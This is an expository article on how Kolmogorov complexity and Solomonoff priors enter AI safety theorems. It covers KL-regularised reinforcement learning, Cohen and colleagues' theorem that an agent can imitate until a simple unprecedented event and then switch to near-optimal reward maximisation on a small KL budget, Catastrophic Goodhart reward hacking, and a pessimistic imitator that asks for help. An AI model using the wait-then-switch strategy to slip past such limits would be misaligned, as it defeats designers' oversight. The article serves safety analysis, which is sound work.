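# Kolmogorov complexity in AI safety bounds: what it costs to specify a goal, an event or a policy

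## Background: how description length becomes probability

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that specifies it. A string of one million ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of one million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Three people reached the idea independently in the 1960s. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Ray Solomonoff (1964) came to it from the problem of induction, Andrei Kolmogorov (1965) from the measurement of information, and Gregory Chaitin (1966) from the nature of randomness.

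AI safety theory draws mostly on Solomonoff's contribution to the subject, his proposal that a learner should give more prior probability to hypotheses with shorter programs. Under such a prior, the number of bits needed to specify a goal, an event or a policy determines the probability an ideal learner assigns it before seeing any data. That number appears as a term in theorems about AI agents. One shows that an agent can behave in simple but inhuman ways while staying within a limit meant to keep it close to a model of human conduct; others offer guarantees.

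### Self-delimiting programs and Kraft's inequality

Every program is written in one fixed programming language as a string of 0s and 1s. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. The language must be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so programs need no end marker.

Bédard illustrates this with a code for four symbols, in which A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111. The stream 0111010110 splits in only one way, into ADABC, and a reader can recognize each codeword as soon as its last bit arrives. If A were instead 10, B 110, C 1 and D 0, the stream 110 could mean B, CA or CCD. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Leonid Levin and Péter Gács in 1974, and Chaitin in 1975, introduced the version of complexity that uses prefix-free programs. K stands for that version throughout.

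One benefit is that programs can be joined without separators. If one program computes a function f and another outputs x, a machine can run the two together and output f(x). So K(f(x)) is at most K(f) + K(x), plus a constant for the code that connects them. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, lists this among the basic properties of K. This is why safety bounds tend to be sums of the bits for the goal, the bits for the event, and a small constant.

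A prefix-free language also lets us turn lengths into probabilities. If each program of n bits has weight 2^-n, Kraft's inequality says that the weights of all the programs in the language add up to at most 1. Bédard's four codewords have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1. To prove the inequality, we put a binary point in front of each program, so that 110 becomes 0.110, and collect all the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins that way. For a program of n bits, these numbers fill an interval of length 2^-n. Two such intervals overlap only if one program is a prefix of the other, which cannot happen in a prefix-free language. Since the intervals don't overlap and all lie between 0 and 1, their total length is at most 1.

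Without the condition, every string could count as a program. There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^-n, so each length would contribute a total weight of 1. The sum over all lengths would then be infinite, and the weights could not be probabilities.

If someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance that the first n tosses spell out a particular n-bit program is 2^-n. The program-length prior is therefore the distribution over programs that comes from choosing each bit at random.

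### The complexity of a function, an event and a policy

An agent's history is the sequence of its actions and observations so far, written a₁o₁a₂o₂ and so on. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) extends K from strings to functions of such histories. The complexity of a function f is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) given x. This covers utility functions, which map a complete history to a number between 0 and 1. If the utility is the sum of the rewards the agent has received, the program is very short.

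An event E is a set of histories, and K(E) is the length of the shortest program that outputs 1 for every history in the set and 0 for every other. Cohen and colleagues give the example of histories after which the agent's next action will probably cause an email to reach the White House. A program for that event is presumably long, because it has to contain some working account of email and of cause and effect. "The agent has reached time-step one million" needs a much shorter program. The complexity of a whole number n is at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n plus a constant, a standard bound that Hutter (2006) lists among the properties of K in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*. For one million, the bound is about 29 bits plus the constant.

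An event has happened by time t if the history up to t, or up to any earlier time, belongs to E. It is unprecedented at time t if it had not happened by time t − 1, so it still counts as unprecedented when it first occurs.

A policy π gives the probability of each action after each history, and K(π) is the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. Such a program always exists for software. Suzuki and Wang (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that any AI system implemented on a computer is a computable function that a finite string can describe. Guarantees that treat people as demonstrators have to assume that such a program also exists for a human being.

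### The Bayes mixture

A Bayesian learner starts with a collection of hypotheses. Each hypothesis ν gives a probability to every possible next symbol, whatever the past has been. The program-length prior gives a hypothesis with an n-bit program the weight 2^-n. (If several programs compute the same hypothesis, it collects the weight of all of them, so its prior is at least 2^-K(ν).)

Each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves its prior probability. Ten extra bits divide it by 1,024, and a hundred divide it by about 10^30. If one hypothesis needs Δ more bits than another, its prior probability is 2^-Δ times the other's. This factor is the complexity penalty.

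After data x, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales so that the weights sum to 1:

w(ν | x) = w(ν) ν(x) / Σ w(ν′) ν′(x), where the sum runs over all hypotheses ν′.

The learner predicts with the average of all hypotheses under these updated weights. This average is the Bayes mixture, ξ:

ξ(next symbol | x) = Σ w(ν | x) ν(next symbol | x).

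When the collection includes every hypothesis that a program can sample from, and the weights come from program length, the method is called Solomonoff induction. Equivalently, as Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) put it in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, ξ gives the probabilities of the outputs of a universal computer whose program tape holds an infinite sequence of random bits. Some programs hang without output, so these probabilities may sum to less than 1, but this matters little for what follows.

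For example, a learner has only two hypotheses about a clerk who approves or refuses requests. Under H₁, which takes 10 bits to describe, the clerk approves everything. Under H₂, which takes 13 bits, the clerk approves everything until the first request in French, then refuses that request and all later ones. Real programs would be longer, but only the 3-bit difference matters. The prior weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 8/9 and 1/9.

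Suppose the clerk now approves a thousand requests, all in English. Both hypotheses gave each approval probability 1, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 8/9 and 1/9. If the next request is in French, the mixture assigns probability 1/9, or about 11%, to a refusal, the same as if the French request had come first. This holds for any number of approved English requests.

Under a different 13-bit rival, the clerk decides every request by tossing a coin. Each approval halves this rival's weight relative to H₁, so ten approvals move the ratio from 8 to 1 to 8,192 to 1 in H₁'s favour. An observation that is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under another offsets exactly one bit of program length. But data can offset description length only where the hypotheses assign different probabilities to the data.

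The general rule follows from dividing one posterior weight by another:

w(ν′ | x) / w(ν | x) = [w(ν′) / w(ν)] × [ν′(x) / ν(x)].

If ν and ν′ have made identical predictions so far, the last factor is 1, and the ratio of their weights is still its initial value. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, writes the update round by round. Each round multiplies every weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to the outcome and by a rescaling factor common to all hypotheses, so equal predictions leave the ratio unchanged. If a hypothesis takes Δ more bits to specify than a well-confirmed one but has made the same predictions, it has at least 2^-Δ times the other's weight until the two first disagree.

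H₂ has the same structure as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents the puzzle with the predicate "green until 2020 and blue thereafter", which fits every green thing examined before 2020 as well as "green" does. A program-length prior gives the strange hypothesis less weight only because the switch requires extra code. The theorem on KL limits relies on hypotheses of this kind, which match a sensible model of people until some unprecedented event and differ from it afterwards.

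### Changing the language, and the impossibility of computing K

The number of extra bits the switch requires depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal languages, there is a constant c, independent of x, such that the values of K(x) in the two languages differ by at most c. The proof uses an interpreter for the second language, written in the first. Any program in the second language can run in the first with this interpreter placed in front, which adds only the interpreter's length. The same argument works in the other direction. Changing the language therefore changes the prior weight 2^-K by a factor of at most 2^c. A later objection to the whole approach starts from the size of c.

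There is also no algorithm that computes K. The argument descends from Berry's paradox, which Bédard states in syllables: "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" is itself a description of nineteen syllables. If some program could compute the complexity of any string, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and output the first one whose complexity is at least m. The length of that longer program is the number of bits needed to write down m, plus a constant. When m is one million, this is about 29 bits plus the constant. The constant does not grow with m, so for large enough m the program is shorter than m bits. This is a contradiction, because no program shorter than m bits can produce a string of complexity at least m. Catt's doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents proofs of this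 result, the invariance theorem and Kraft's inequality in the proof checker HOL4.

*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) explains that we can't find K(x) simply by running every program up to a certain length and picking the shortest that outputs x, because some programs never stop and no general method can identify them. We can still approximate K(x) from above. Any explicit program for x gives an upper bound, and further search can lower it, but *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that in general no one can certify that the best program found so far is the shortest.

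K(E) is not computable, but safety bounds that depend on it can still be used. If a theorem shows that some quantity is at most K(E) plus a constant, the bound still holds when an engineer replaces K(E) with the length of any program for E that she can write, because K(E) is never larger than that length. Showing that an event is complex is harder, and no general procedure exists for it. The mixture ξ is not computable either, but Cohen and colleagues prove that a program can produce a sequence of estimates that converges to it.

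### KL divergence and KL-regularised reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so as to receive more. Designers seldom manage to write a reward that matches what they want in every situation. Cohen and colleagues mention researchers who tried to get a simulated humanoid to walk and got "crazy locomotion" instead. A common remedy is to hold the agent close to a base policy, one whose behaviour is already familiar, and the usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice of action it is

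KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / β(a)],

where π is the agent's policy, β is the base policy and the sum runs over the possible actions a. It measures evidence. If the agent's policy is in fact choosing the actions, KL(π ‖ β) is the average strength of the evidence that an observer gets for π over β.

The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. One bit is 0.693 nats (the natural logarithm of 2), and one nat is 1.44 bits. If the base policy takes some action 1% of the time and the agent always takes it, the divergence is the logarithm of 100, which is 4.6 nats or 6.6 bits.

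The KL divergence for a whole episode is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the agent's own actions. Cohen and colleagues take the worst case over what the agent might observe. A KL budget caps this total. With a budget of 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, the agent can take with certainty a course of action that the base policy would take with a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the agent maximises either its reward subject to a limit on the KL divergence, or its reward minus λ times the KL divergence, where the designers choose λ. In the penalty version, the optimal probabilities are the base probabilities multiplied by e^(reward/λ) and rescaled to sum to 1.

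For instance, suppose the base policy gives a normal answer 99% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time, and a flawed reward function scores the normal answer 0.5 and the odd answer 1. The best policy then gives the odd answer 11% of the time with λ = 0.2, 60% with λ = 0.1, and more than 99% with λ = 0.05. The base policy is the same in all three cases, but a weaker penalty lets the reward outweigh it.

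For language models, the base policy is a network trained to predict text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts a copy of it. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularised agents of this kind, and named ChatGPT as the most prominent example. KL divergence is appealing for safety because if the base policy gives an action probability zero, any policy that takes the action with positive probability has infinite divergence, and no finite budget allows it. Actions that are merely very unlikely under the base policy add to the divergence in proportion to the logarithm of their rarity.

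That protection is only as good as the base policy. Designers would like the agent to stay close to a trusted policy, usually the behaviour of people they trust to avoid the outcomes they fear. But they only have a learned model of that policy, such as ξ conditioned on many of those people's actions. The order of the two policies in the formula matters. If the trusted policy never presses a certain button, while the learned model gives pressing it a probability of 1%, then KL(trusted ‖ model) is only 0.01 nats, but KL(model ‖ trusted) is infinite.

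Bayesian learning does well when measured by the KL divergence that puts the trusted policy first. If data come from a source μ, Hutter's bound on prediction error limits the total KL divergence from μ to the learned model ξ, over an unlimited future, to at most K(μ) × 0.693 nats. If a 1,000-bit program describes the demonstrator, the total is at most 693 nats, so the average error per step shrinks towards zero. However, a KL limit on an agent puts the agent first and the learned model second, and Hutter's bound does not cap how far an agent within that limit may stray from the people the model imitates.

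## The case that simple behaviour slips through a KL limit

An agent may behave nothing like the people a learned model imitates, even if the model is close to those people and a KL limit keeps the agent close to the model. This is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule by which two towns that are each 10 miles from a third are at most 20 miles from each other.

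In the earlier button example, the trusted policy never presses the button, the learned model presses it 1% of the time, and KL(trusted ‖ model) is 0.01 nats. An agent that presses the button 5% of the time has a divergence of only 0.04 nats from the model, but an infinite divergence from the trusted policy. If the model pressed the button once in a million times and the agent five times in a million, both finite divergences would be about ten thousand times smaller, and the agent's divergence from the trusted policy would still be infinite.

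The protection therefore depends on how much probability the model leaves on things the demonstrators would never do. Cohen and colleagues (UAI 2025) analyse this for the Bayes mixture ξ. Their Theorem 1 shows that, once something simple happens for the first time, ξ leaves enough probability for an agent to pursue a simple goal almost as well as possible with limited KL divergence from ξ.

### The theorem

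The agent takes over from the demonstrators after some history h and acts until step m. The mixture ξ's predictions of actions are the base policy, and its predictions of observations are the agent's model of the world. For a utility function U, the value of a policy is the expected utility of following it after h, with ξ predicting the observations. V* is the highest value any policy can reach.

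Theorem 1 involves a constant d that depends only on the programming language. Take any utility function U, any event E that happens for the first time at the end of h, and any number v below V*. Then there is a policy whose value is above v and whose KL divergence from ξ, over the whole of the remaining episode, is at most Δ bits, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d,

and ξ(h) is the probability that ξ gave to the observations in h. The formula has no term for how the demonstrators behaved, so the bound is the same for careful demonstrators as for reckless ones.

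### The proof

The clerk who approves or refuses requests is a small example of the mechanism. After a thousand approvals in English, the mixture assigns probability 1/9 to a refusal of the first request in French. If an agent with this mixture as its base policy refuses every French request, the first refusal adds log 9, or 2.2 nats, to the KL divergence. That refusal also rules out the hypothesis that the clerk approves everything, so the mixture then assigns probability 1 to each further refusal, and the total stays at 2.2 nats however many French requests the agent refuses.

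The proof applies the same trick to every hypothesis in the mixture at once. It first writes a near-optimal policy as a short program that contains U and finds good actions by brute force. The program computes ξ's predictions more and more accurately, works out which actions lead to the highest expected utility, and stops when the value it has found passes a target. The resulting policy, π*, may behave in very elaborate ways, but its program needs only U, the target and some fixed search code.

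Now take any program s in the language, computing some hypothesis ν, and write a longer program s′ that does the following:

- as long as E has not happened, run s;
- once E has happened, run π*.

The program s′ computes a hypothesis ν′ that matches ν until E occurs and optimises U afterwards. Turning s into s′ requires adding code for E, U and the target, plus a fixed amount of code to connect them. This adds at most Δ bits, so the prior weight of s′ is at least 2^-Δ times that of s.

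The data cannot change this ratio. E has only just happened, so ν and ν′ have assigned the same probabilities to everything in h. By the rule for posterior ratios, the weight of s′ is still at least 2^-Δ times the weight of s, however long h is.

Every program has such a double, and different programs have different doubles. The posterior weights of all programs sum to 1, so the weights of the doubles sum to at least 2^-Δ. (The sum has to run over programs because two hypotheses that differ only after E have the same ν′.) From now on all the doubles make the same predictions, namely those of π*. So for any sequence of future actions a, whatever the observations turn out to be,

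ξ(a) ≥ 2^-Δ × π*(a).

The log-ratio of π*(a) to ξ(a) is therefore at most Δ bits for every sequence the agent might produce. KL(π* ‖ ξ) is the average of that log-ratio over the agent's own actions, so it is also at most Δ bits.

In nats, the bound is Δ × ln 2, or 0.693Δ. The paper's preprint states it as Δ divided by log 2. In base 2, multiplying and dividing by log 2 give the same result, because log 2 is 1. With natural logarithms, dividing gives 1.44Δ nats, which is about twice as large. The printed bound is still true, but looser than the derivation supports.

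Most of the KL divergence accumulates in the first steps after the switch. Suppose the doubles' complexity penalty, Δ, is 360 bits, and the hypotheses that describe ordinary human conduct give each of the agent's new actions a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each action then increases the doubles' weight relative to those hypotheses by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. After about 36 actions this gain offsets the whole penalty, and soon ξ predicts π* with near certainty. This can happen because ξ is conditioned on the agent's actions as if the demonstrator had chosen them.

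### What each term costs

K(U) is small when the utility is a sum of rewards. The program must also contain m, the number of the last step, and the length of the episode affects the bound only through m. Doubling the length adds only about one bit, so the bound per step nearly halves. Cohen and colleagues advise people who fine-tune language models to watch the total KL divergence rather than the divergence per token (a word or piece of a word).

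K(E) depends on which event the agent uses. The theorem holds for every event that has just happened for the first time, so the simplest such event gives the best bound.

K(v·ξ(h)) is the length of the shortest program that outputs v·ξ(h), the threshold at which the search stops. The threshold is v·ξ(h) rather than v because ξ's predictions after h are fractions, whose numerator is the probability of h together with what follows and whose denominator is the probability of h. A program can approximate both from below, with estimates that only rise. The fraction can rise or fall as these estimates rise, so the program can never confirm that the value has passed v. Multiplying the value by ξ(h) removes the denominator. Estimates of the product only rise, so the search can safely end once an estimate passes v·ξ(h).

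We can make the product v·ξ(h) easy to write down, even though ξ(h) is a tiny number with endless digits, because the theorem allows any v below V*. Suppose ξ(h) is about 2^-n, with n around 10¹². In binary, V*·ξ(h) then begins with roughly a trillion zeros after the point. If we keep only the first few digits after those zeros, we get a number slightly below V*·ξ(h). To specify it, we need the number of zeros and the digits we kept.

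Specifying the number of zeros, n, takes about 50 bits plus a constant, by the bound log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness* gives a bound of log₂ n plus a constant, or about 40 bits here, for programs that need not mark their own end. Using a prefix-free language, in which programs must mark their own end, adds the other 10 bits. Bringing v within a fraction ε of V* takes about log₂(1/ε) binary digits. Ten digits bring it within about a thousandth, for a total of about 60 bits.

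The constant d covers the code that tests for E, runs the search and switches from one to the other. Cohen and colleagues give no value for it, and people disagree about whether such constants are small enough to matter.

Here is an illustrative total. Only the 60 bits come from a calculation, and the other figures are invented round numbers.

| Term | What the bits specify | Illustrative bits |
|---|---|---|
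| K(U) | the reward function and the last step | 100 |
| K(E) | the event that triggers the switch | 100 |
| K(v·ξ(h)) | when to stop searching for a better policy | 60 |
| d | the connecting code | 100 |
| Δ | | 360 |

360 bits is about 250 nats (the preprint divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives 519). Over an episode of a million steps, that is 0.00025 nats per step. Whether 250 nats is a lot depends on the budget. The paper's experiment with a language model used budgets of only 10 and 20 nats, but an agent allowed a thousandth of a nat per step would have 1,000 nats over a million steps, four times what it needs.

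### Waiting for something new

Theorem 1 applies when E first happens, but an agent can plan for that moment. An agent that copies ξ exactly uses none of its KL budget, so it can imitate people until E occurs and then use the whole budget to change its behaviour. Before E, an observer would see only the base policy. Cohen and colleagues point out that this strategy works as long as the utility function does not require urgent action.

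More training data helps only with events that have already happened. Once demonstrators have acted for a while after an event, the doubles that switch at that event have made bad predictions and lost their weight. By Proposition 2 of the paper, the complexity of the simplest event that first happens after time t grows more slowly, as t increases, than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it eventually falls below log₂ log₂ log₂ t, which is only about 3 when t is 10¹⁰⁰.

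The proof uses only events of the form "step T has arrived", whose complexity is K(T) plus a constant. Zvonkin and Levin showed in 1970 how simple the simplest future step can be. Let f be any computable function that never decreases and tends to infinity. For each whole number n, let T(n) be the first step at which f reaches n. A program can find T(n) from n and the code for f, so K(T(n)) is not much more than log₂ n. Take a large t and let n be f(t) rounded down. Step T(n+1) comes after t, and its complexity is only about log₂ n, far less than f(t).

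The proposition doesn't limit how long the agent must wait, and the simplest number ahead might be very far away. But fairly simple numbers come up often enough. Suppose the current step is 748,301,224,519. A typical number of this size takes about 50 bits to specify. The next power of two, 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion), takes only about 10 bits plus a constant, because we need to specify only the exponent, 40. There is always another power of two by the time the step number doubles.

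More data raises K(v·ξ(h)), because a longer history is less probable. If doubling the data doubles n, the term grows by about one bit, which adds about 0.7 nats to the KL divergence of the switch.

All of this is consistent with Hutter's bound, under which the mixture's total prediction error is finite. If the demonstrator behaves as usual after E, the 2^-Δ of weight on the doubles adds roughly 2^-Δ nats to the mixture's error. For Δ = 360, that is far too small for any test of predictive accuracy to detect.

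### Bounding the reward, or changing the measure

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identified a different way for a KL limit to fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Its first theorem is that an arbitrarily small KL divergence from a heavy-tailed starting distribution is enough to reach an arbitrarily high average reward.

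The method is to make huge rewards slightly more common. Suppose the base policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t², for t of at least 1. It then gets rewards above 1,000 one time in a million. If the agent gets them 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 20, and the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats. Larger rewards allow the same gain with less divergence. If the agent gets rewards above one million one time in 100,000, its average reward again rises by about 20, but the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. When the huge rewards are errors in the reward function, the agent need not become any more useful.

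Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this failure, and prove that with light tails the gain in reward shrinks to zero along with the KL divergence. A bounded reward does not remove the problem in Theorem 1, where utility lies between 0 and 1. The agent there gains by following a high-scoring policy for the rest of the episode, rather than by relying on rare, very high rewards. It adds to the KL divergence only once, when it adopts that policy.

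They also searched for token sequences that a reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. The best had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the language model Llama 2-chat, or roughly −10 nats per token over 133 tokens. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would gain about 0.03 in reward. A KL limit works well against an exploit like this because the base model assigns a low probability to nearly every token. The policies in Theorem 1 have a low KL divergence because the base policy can predict their actions after the first few.

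Another option is to limit the agent's total variation distance from the base policy instead of its KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of action sequences. Cohen and colleagues prove that this limit does worse than a KL limit. By their Theorem 2, if an agent maximises utility subject to a cap on this distance, any action it takes more often than the base policy does must be one that maximises utility. Otherwise, the agent could raise its utility without increasing the distance by moving a little probability from that action to a better one.

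The agent uses every departure from the base policy for all-out maximisation, which is what the limit was meant to prevent. This is true even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. With a cap of 0.05, an agent can press a button 5% of the time when the base policy never presses it, which no finite KL budget would allow.

In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that both the individual tokens and a high-level summary of the agent's output would have to look normal. The reader suspected that strange behaviour with a low KL divergence would still look strange in summary. This may help, but summarising two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. So if both comparisons use the same mixture, the limit on summaries must be tighter than the limit on full outputs to exclude anything new.

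### Cheap for an optimiser, rare in samples

Theorem 1 does not imply that ξ by itself is dangerous. If we sampled actions from ξ, the guaranteed minimum chance of seeing the switch to π* at E would be only 2^-Δ, or about 4 in 10¹⁰⁹ for Δ = 360. The true chance may be higher, since other hypotheses can predict some of the same actions.

Two of the paper's four authors, Cohen and Hutter, defend pure imitation on similar grounds in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), which replies to six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would cause human extinction. One argument, which they take from Krueger, is that "accomplish X" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might settle on the optimal version. They answer that an imitator has to account for all of its data, and that a model in which people act like people in most contexts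 but like perfect optimisers in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome".

That cumbersome model is the ν′ of the proof. Cohen and Hutter are right that it deserves little weight, and Theorem 1 is consistent with this. An imitator samples from its hypotheses in proportion to their weight, so a hypothesis with weight 2^-360 almost never affects what it does. But a KL-regularised agent looks for whatever scores well, and acting on that hypothesis raises its KL divergence by only the logarithm of the improbability, about 250 nats.

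A budget below 250 nats doesn't rule out the switch either. When E happens, the agent can toss a biased coin, follow π* on heads and keep imitating on tails. If heads has probability q, the KL divergence is at most q times what it would be if the agent always switched, because the divergence is an average over the agent's behaviour. The agent can switch 10% of the time with a budget of 25 nats and 1% of the time with 2.5 nats, compared with 4 in 10¹⁰⁹ for the imitator. The budget would have to be very small to make such switching rare, and the agent could then hardly improve on the base policy.

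If designers use a penalty of λ per nat instead of a budget, the agent gains from the switch only if the extra utility exceeds 250λ. With utility between 0 and 1, the gain is at most 1, so any λ above 0.004 deters the switch in this example. But designers often add up rewards over the episode, and then the gain grows with the number of steps while the penalty hardly changes. An extra 0.1 per step over a million steps adds up to 100,000, which exceeds the penalty for any λ below 400.

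This argument assumes that the agent finds the policy, but Theorem 1 proves only that a high-scoring policy with low KL divergence exists. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for any KL budget, some program approaches the best value achievable within that budget as its computing time grows without limit. If the budget is above the bound, the program will end up with π* or a policy that scores at least as well. However, the program searches through all possible policies, so we can infer little from this result about a real training run.

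In practice, reinforcement learning learns from behaviour that the agent tries. In the example above, the switch needed about 36 actions in a row, each with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If reward improves a little after the first action, training can make that action common, then the next, and so on. But if reward improves only after all 36, trial and error will practically never find the full sequence. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), which studies how the base model affects exploration, cites earlier results for problems where an action's value is a linear function of known features. In these problems, a learner that can only run each episode from the start may need an infeasible number of episodes, even when the best action is better than the others by a clear margin. The problem becomes tractable if the learner can return to situations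 it has already reached and try again from there.

Kwa and colleagues add a similar caveat to their own theorem. The low-KL policies they construct are one family of high-scoring policies among others, and which policy emerges depends on the training dynamics.

### Whether high reward is harmful

The theorem holds for any simple utility function, including one that captures exactly what the designers want, in which case a low-KL policy that nearly maximises it would be good news. The result is a warning only if near-maximal reward tends to come with bad outcomes. Cohen and colleagues assume that it does, since designers add a KL limit when they already distrust their reward function. ξ's predictions determine which policies count as near-optimal, so if those predictions are wrong about what happens after E, the policy will pursue high reward but may not get it.

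Some readers in the forum discussion worried less about high reward than about limits based on imitation. One argued that rewards extrapolate further than behaviour does. A person might reasonably give a high reward for winning a game of chess or curing malaria, even if the steps involved were ones they would never take. This is a fair objection to treating every departure from human behaviour as a failure, and for some tasks we may want the simple, inhuman policy. But a KL limit does not separate these tasks from the others. The KL divergence added by switching to the simple policy depends on how many bits it takes to specify the reward function, and a flawed reward function can be as short as a sound one. It may well be shorter, since a program that counts points in a game needs far fewer bits than a faithful account of what people want.

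## The case for an imitator that asks for help

Theorem 1 depends on ξ being an average. Even a model of the demonstrator with very little weight adds some probability to that average, which an agent can exploit. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average with a minimum, so that an action gets a high probability only if every plausible model gives it one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) had already described an imitator that works this way and asks the demonstrator for help when the models disagree.

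### How the pessimistic imitator chooses

The imitator keeps a posterior weight for each model of the demonstrator, and updates the weights only when the demonstrator chooses the action. At every step it does the following:

1. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The models it keeps are the top set.
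2. Give each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
3. Pick an action with those probabilities. If the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Designers set α, a number between 0 and 1. A smaller α lets in more models, up to 1/α, and makes the imitator ask for help more often.

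In the clerk example, H₁ (approve everything) has weight 8/9 and H₂ (refuse once a request comes in French) has weight 1/9. With α = 0.05, the top set contains both. Both predict approval of an English request, so the imitator approves it. For the first French request, H₁ assigns probability 0 to refusal and H₂ assigns probability 0 to approval, so the minimum for each action is 0 and the imitator asks. The clerk's answer rules out one hypothesis, and the imitator can then handle French requests without help. ξ would refuse 11% of the time here instead of asking. With α = 0.2, H₂ has too little weight to enter the top set, so the imitator approves without asking, which is a mistake if H₂ is true.

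Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also simulated an employee of a travel agency who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the employee says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Twelve such probabilities describe the employee completely, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the employee's actual set.

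With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 random seeds, and no client quit. Clients needed recommendations in about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator made roughly 96% of the recommendations without help. After 1,000 steps of one run, the models in the top set assigned one particular recommendation probabilities between 11% and 44%. The model with the most weight assigned it 22%, but the imitator used 11%, the lowest of these probabilities.

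### What the theorems guarantee

All the results assume that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the models. If its prior weight is w, the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Designers who accept a failure probability of δ therefore need α to be below δw.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the reason with a stock price in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The price is 1 divided by the true model's posterior weight. When the data come from the true model, the expected price never rises, so nobody can profit on average by holding the stock. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling at that point. So the chance is at most δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the true model's weight never falls below δw. This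 keeps the model in the top set, because δw is above α and the weights of all the models sum to 1.

As long as the true model is in the top set, the minimum can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability for any action. Suppose the imitator asks for help with probability θ. It takes a given action by itself at most as often as the demonstrator would, and when it asks, the demonstrator takes that action at the usual rate, so the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. If θ is 10%, an action that the demonstrator takes once in 1,000 times has a probability of at most 1.1 in 1,000.

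If the demonstrator would never do something, this bound is zero. The overall chance that the imitator ever causes an event that the demonstrator would never cause is therefore at most δ. (This requires that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whoever chose it.)

For events that are merely rare, the factor 1 + θ compounds from step to step, so the result depends on how often the imitator asks. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

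E[Σ θ³] ≤ S, where S = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

|A| is the number of available actions and the sum runs over all future steps. The cube comes from the way the imitator learns. The squared disagreement between models has a finite sum over the steps at which the imitator sees the demonstrator act, but it sees this only when it asks, which adds another factor of θ.

The number of queries may still be infinite. If θ at step t were 1/√t, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the expected number of queries would grow without limit. However, the expected number in the first t steps is at most (S t²)^(1/3), so the average number per step tends to zero.

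Their last theorem covers a bad event that the demonstrator would cause with probability p within t steps. Provided the true model stays in the top set, the imitator causes it with probability at most about

t²S / [log(t²S / 27p)]³,

leaving out a small correction. This tends to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. In the restaurant example, if all models start with equal weight, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The bound then falls below 1 only when p is less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). S itself is no more informative, since the sum of cubes over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway. The imitator did far better in the simulation than these two theorems can show.

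### Holding an agent close to the imitator

The guarantee for reinforcement learning needs only the fact that the minimum is never above the truth. Let ν_α be the imitator's probabilities for acting alone, μ the demonstrator's policy and π the agent's policy. While the true model is in the top set, ν_α(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action a, and so

log [π(a) / ν_α(a)] ≥ log [π(a) / μ(a)].

Averaging over the agent's actions gives KL(π ‖ ν_α) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ). An agent that stays within b nats of the imitator is therefore within b nats of the demonstrator.

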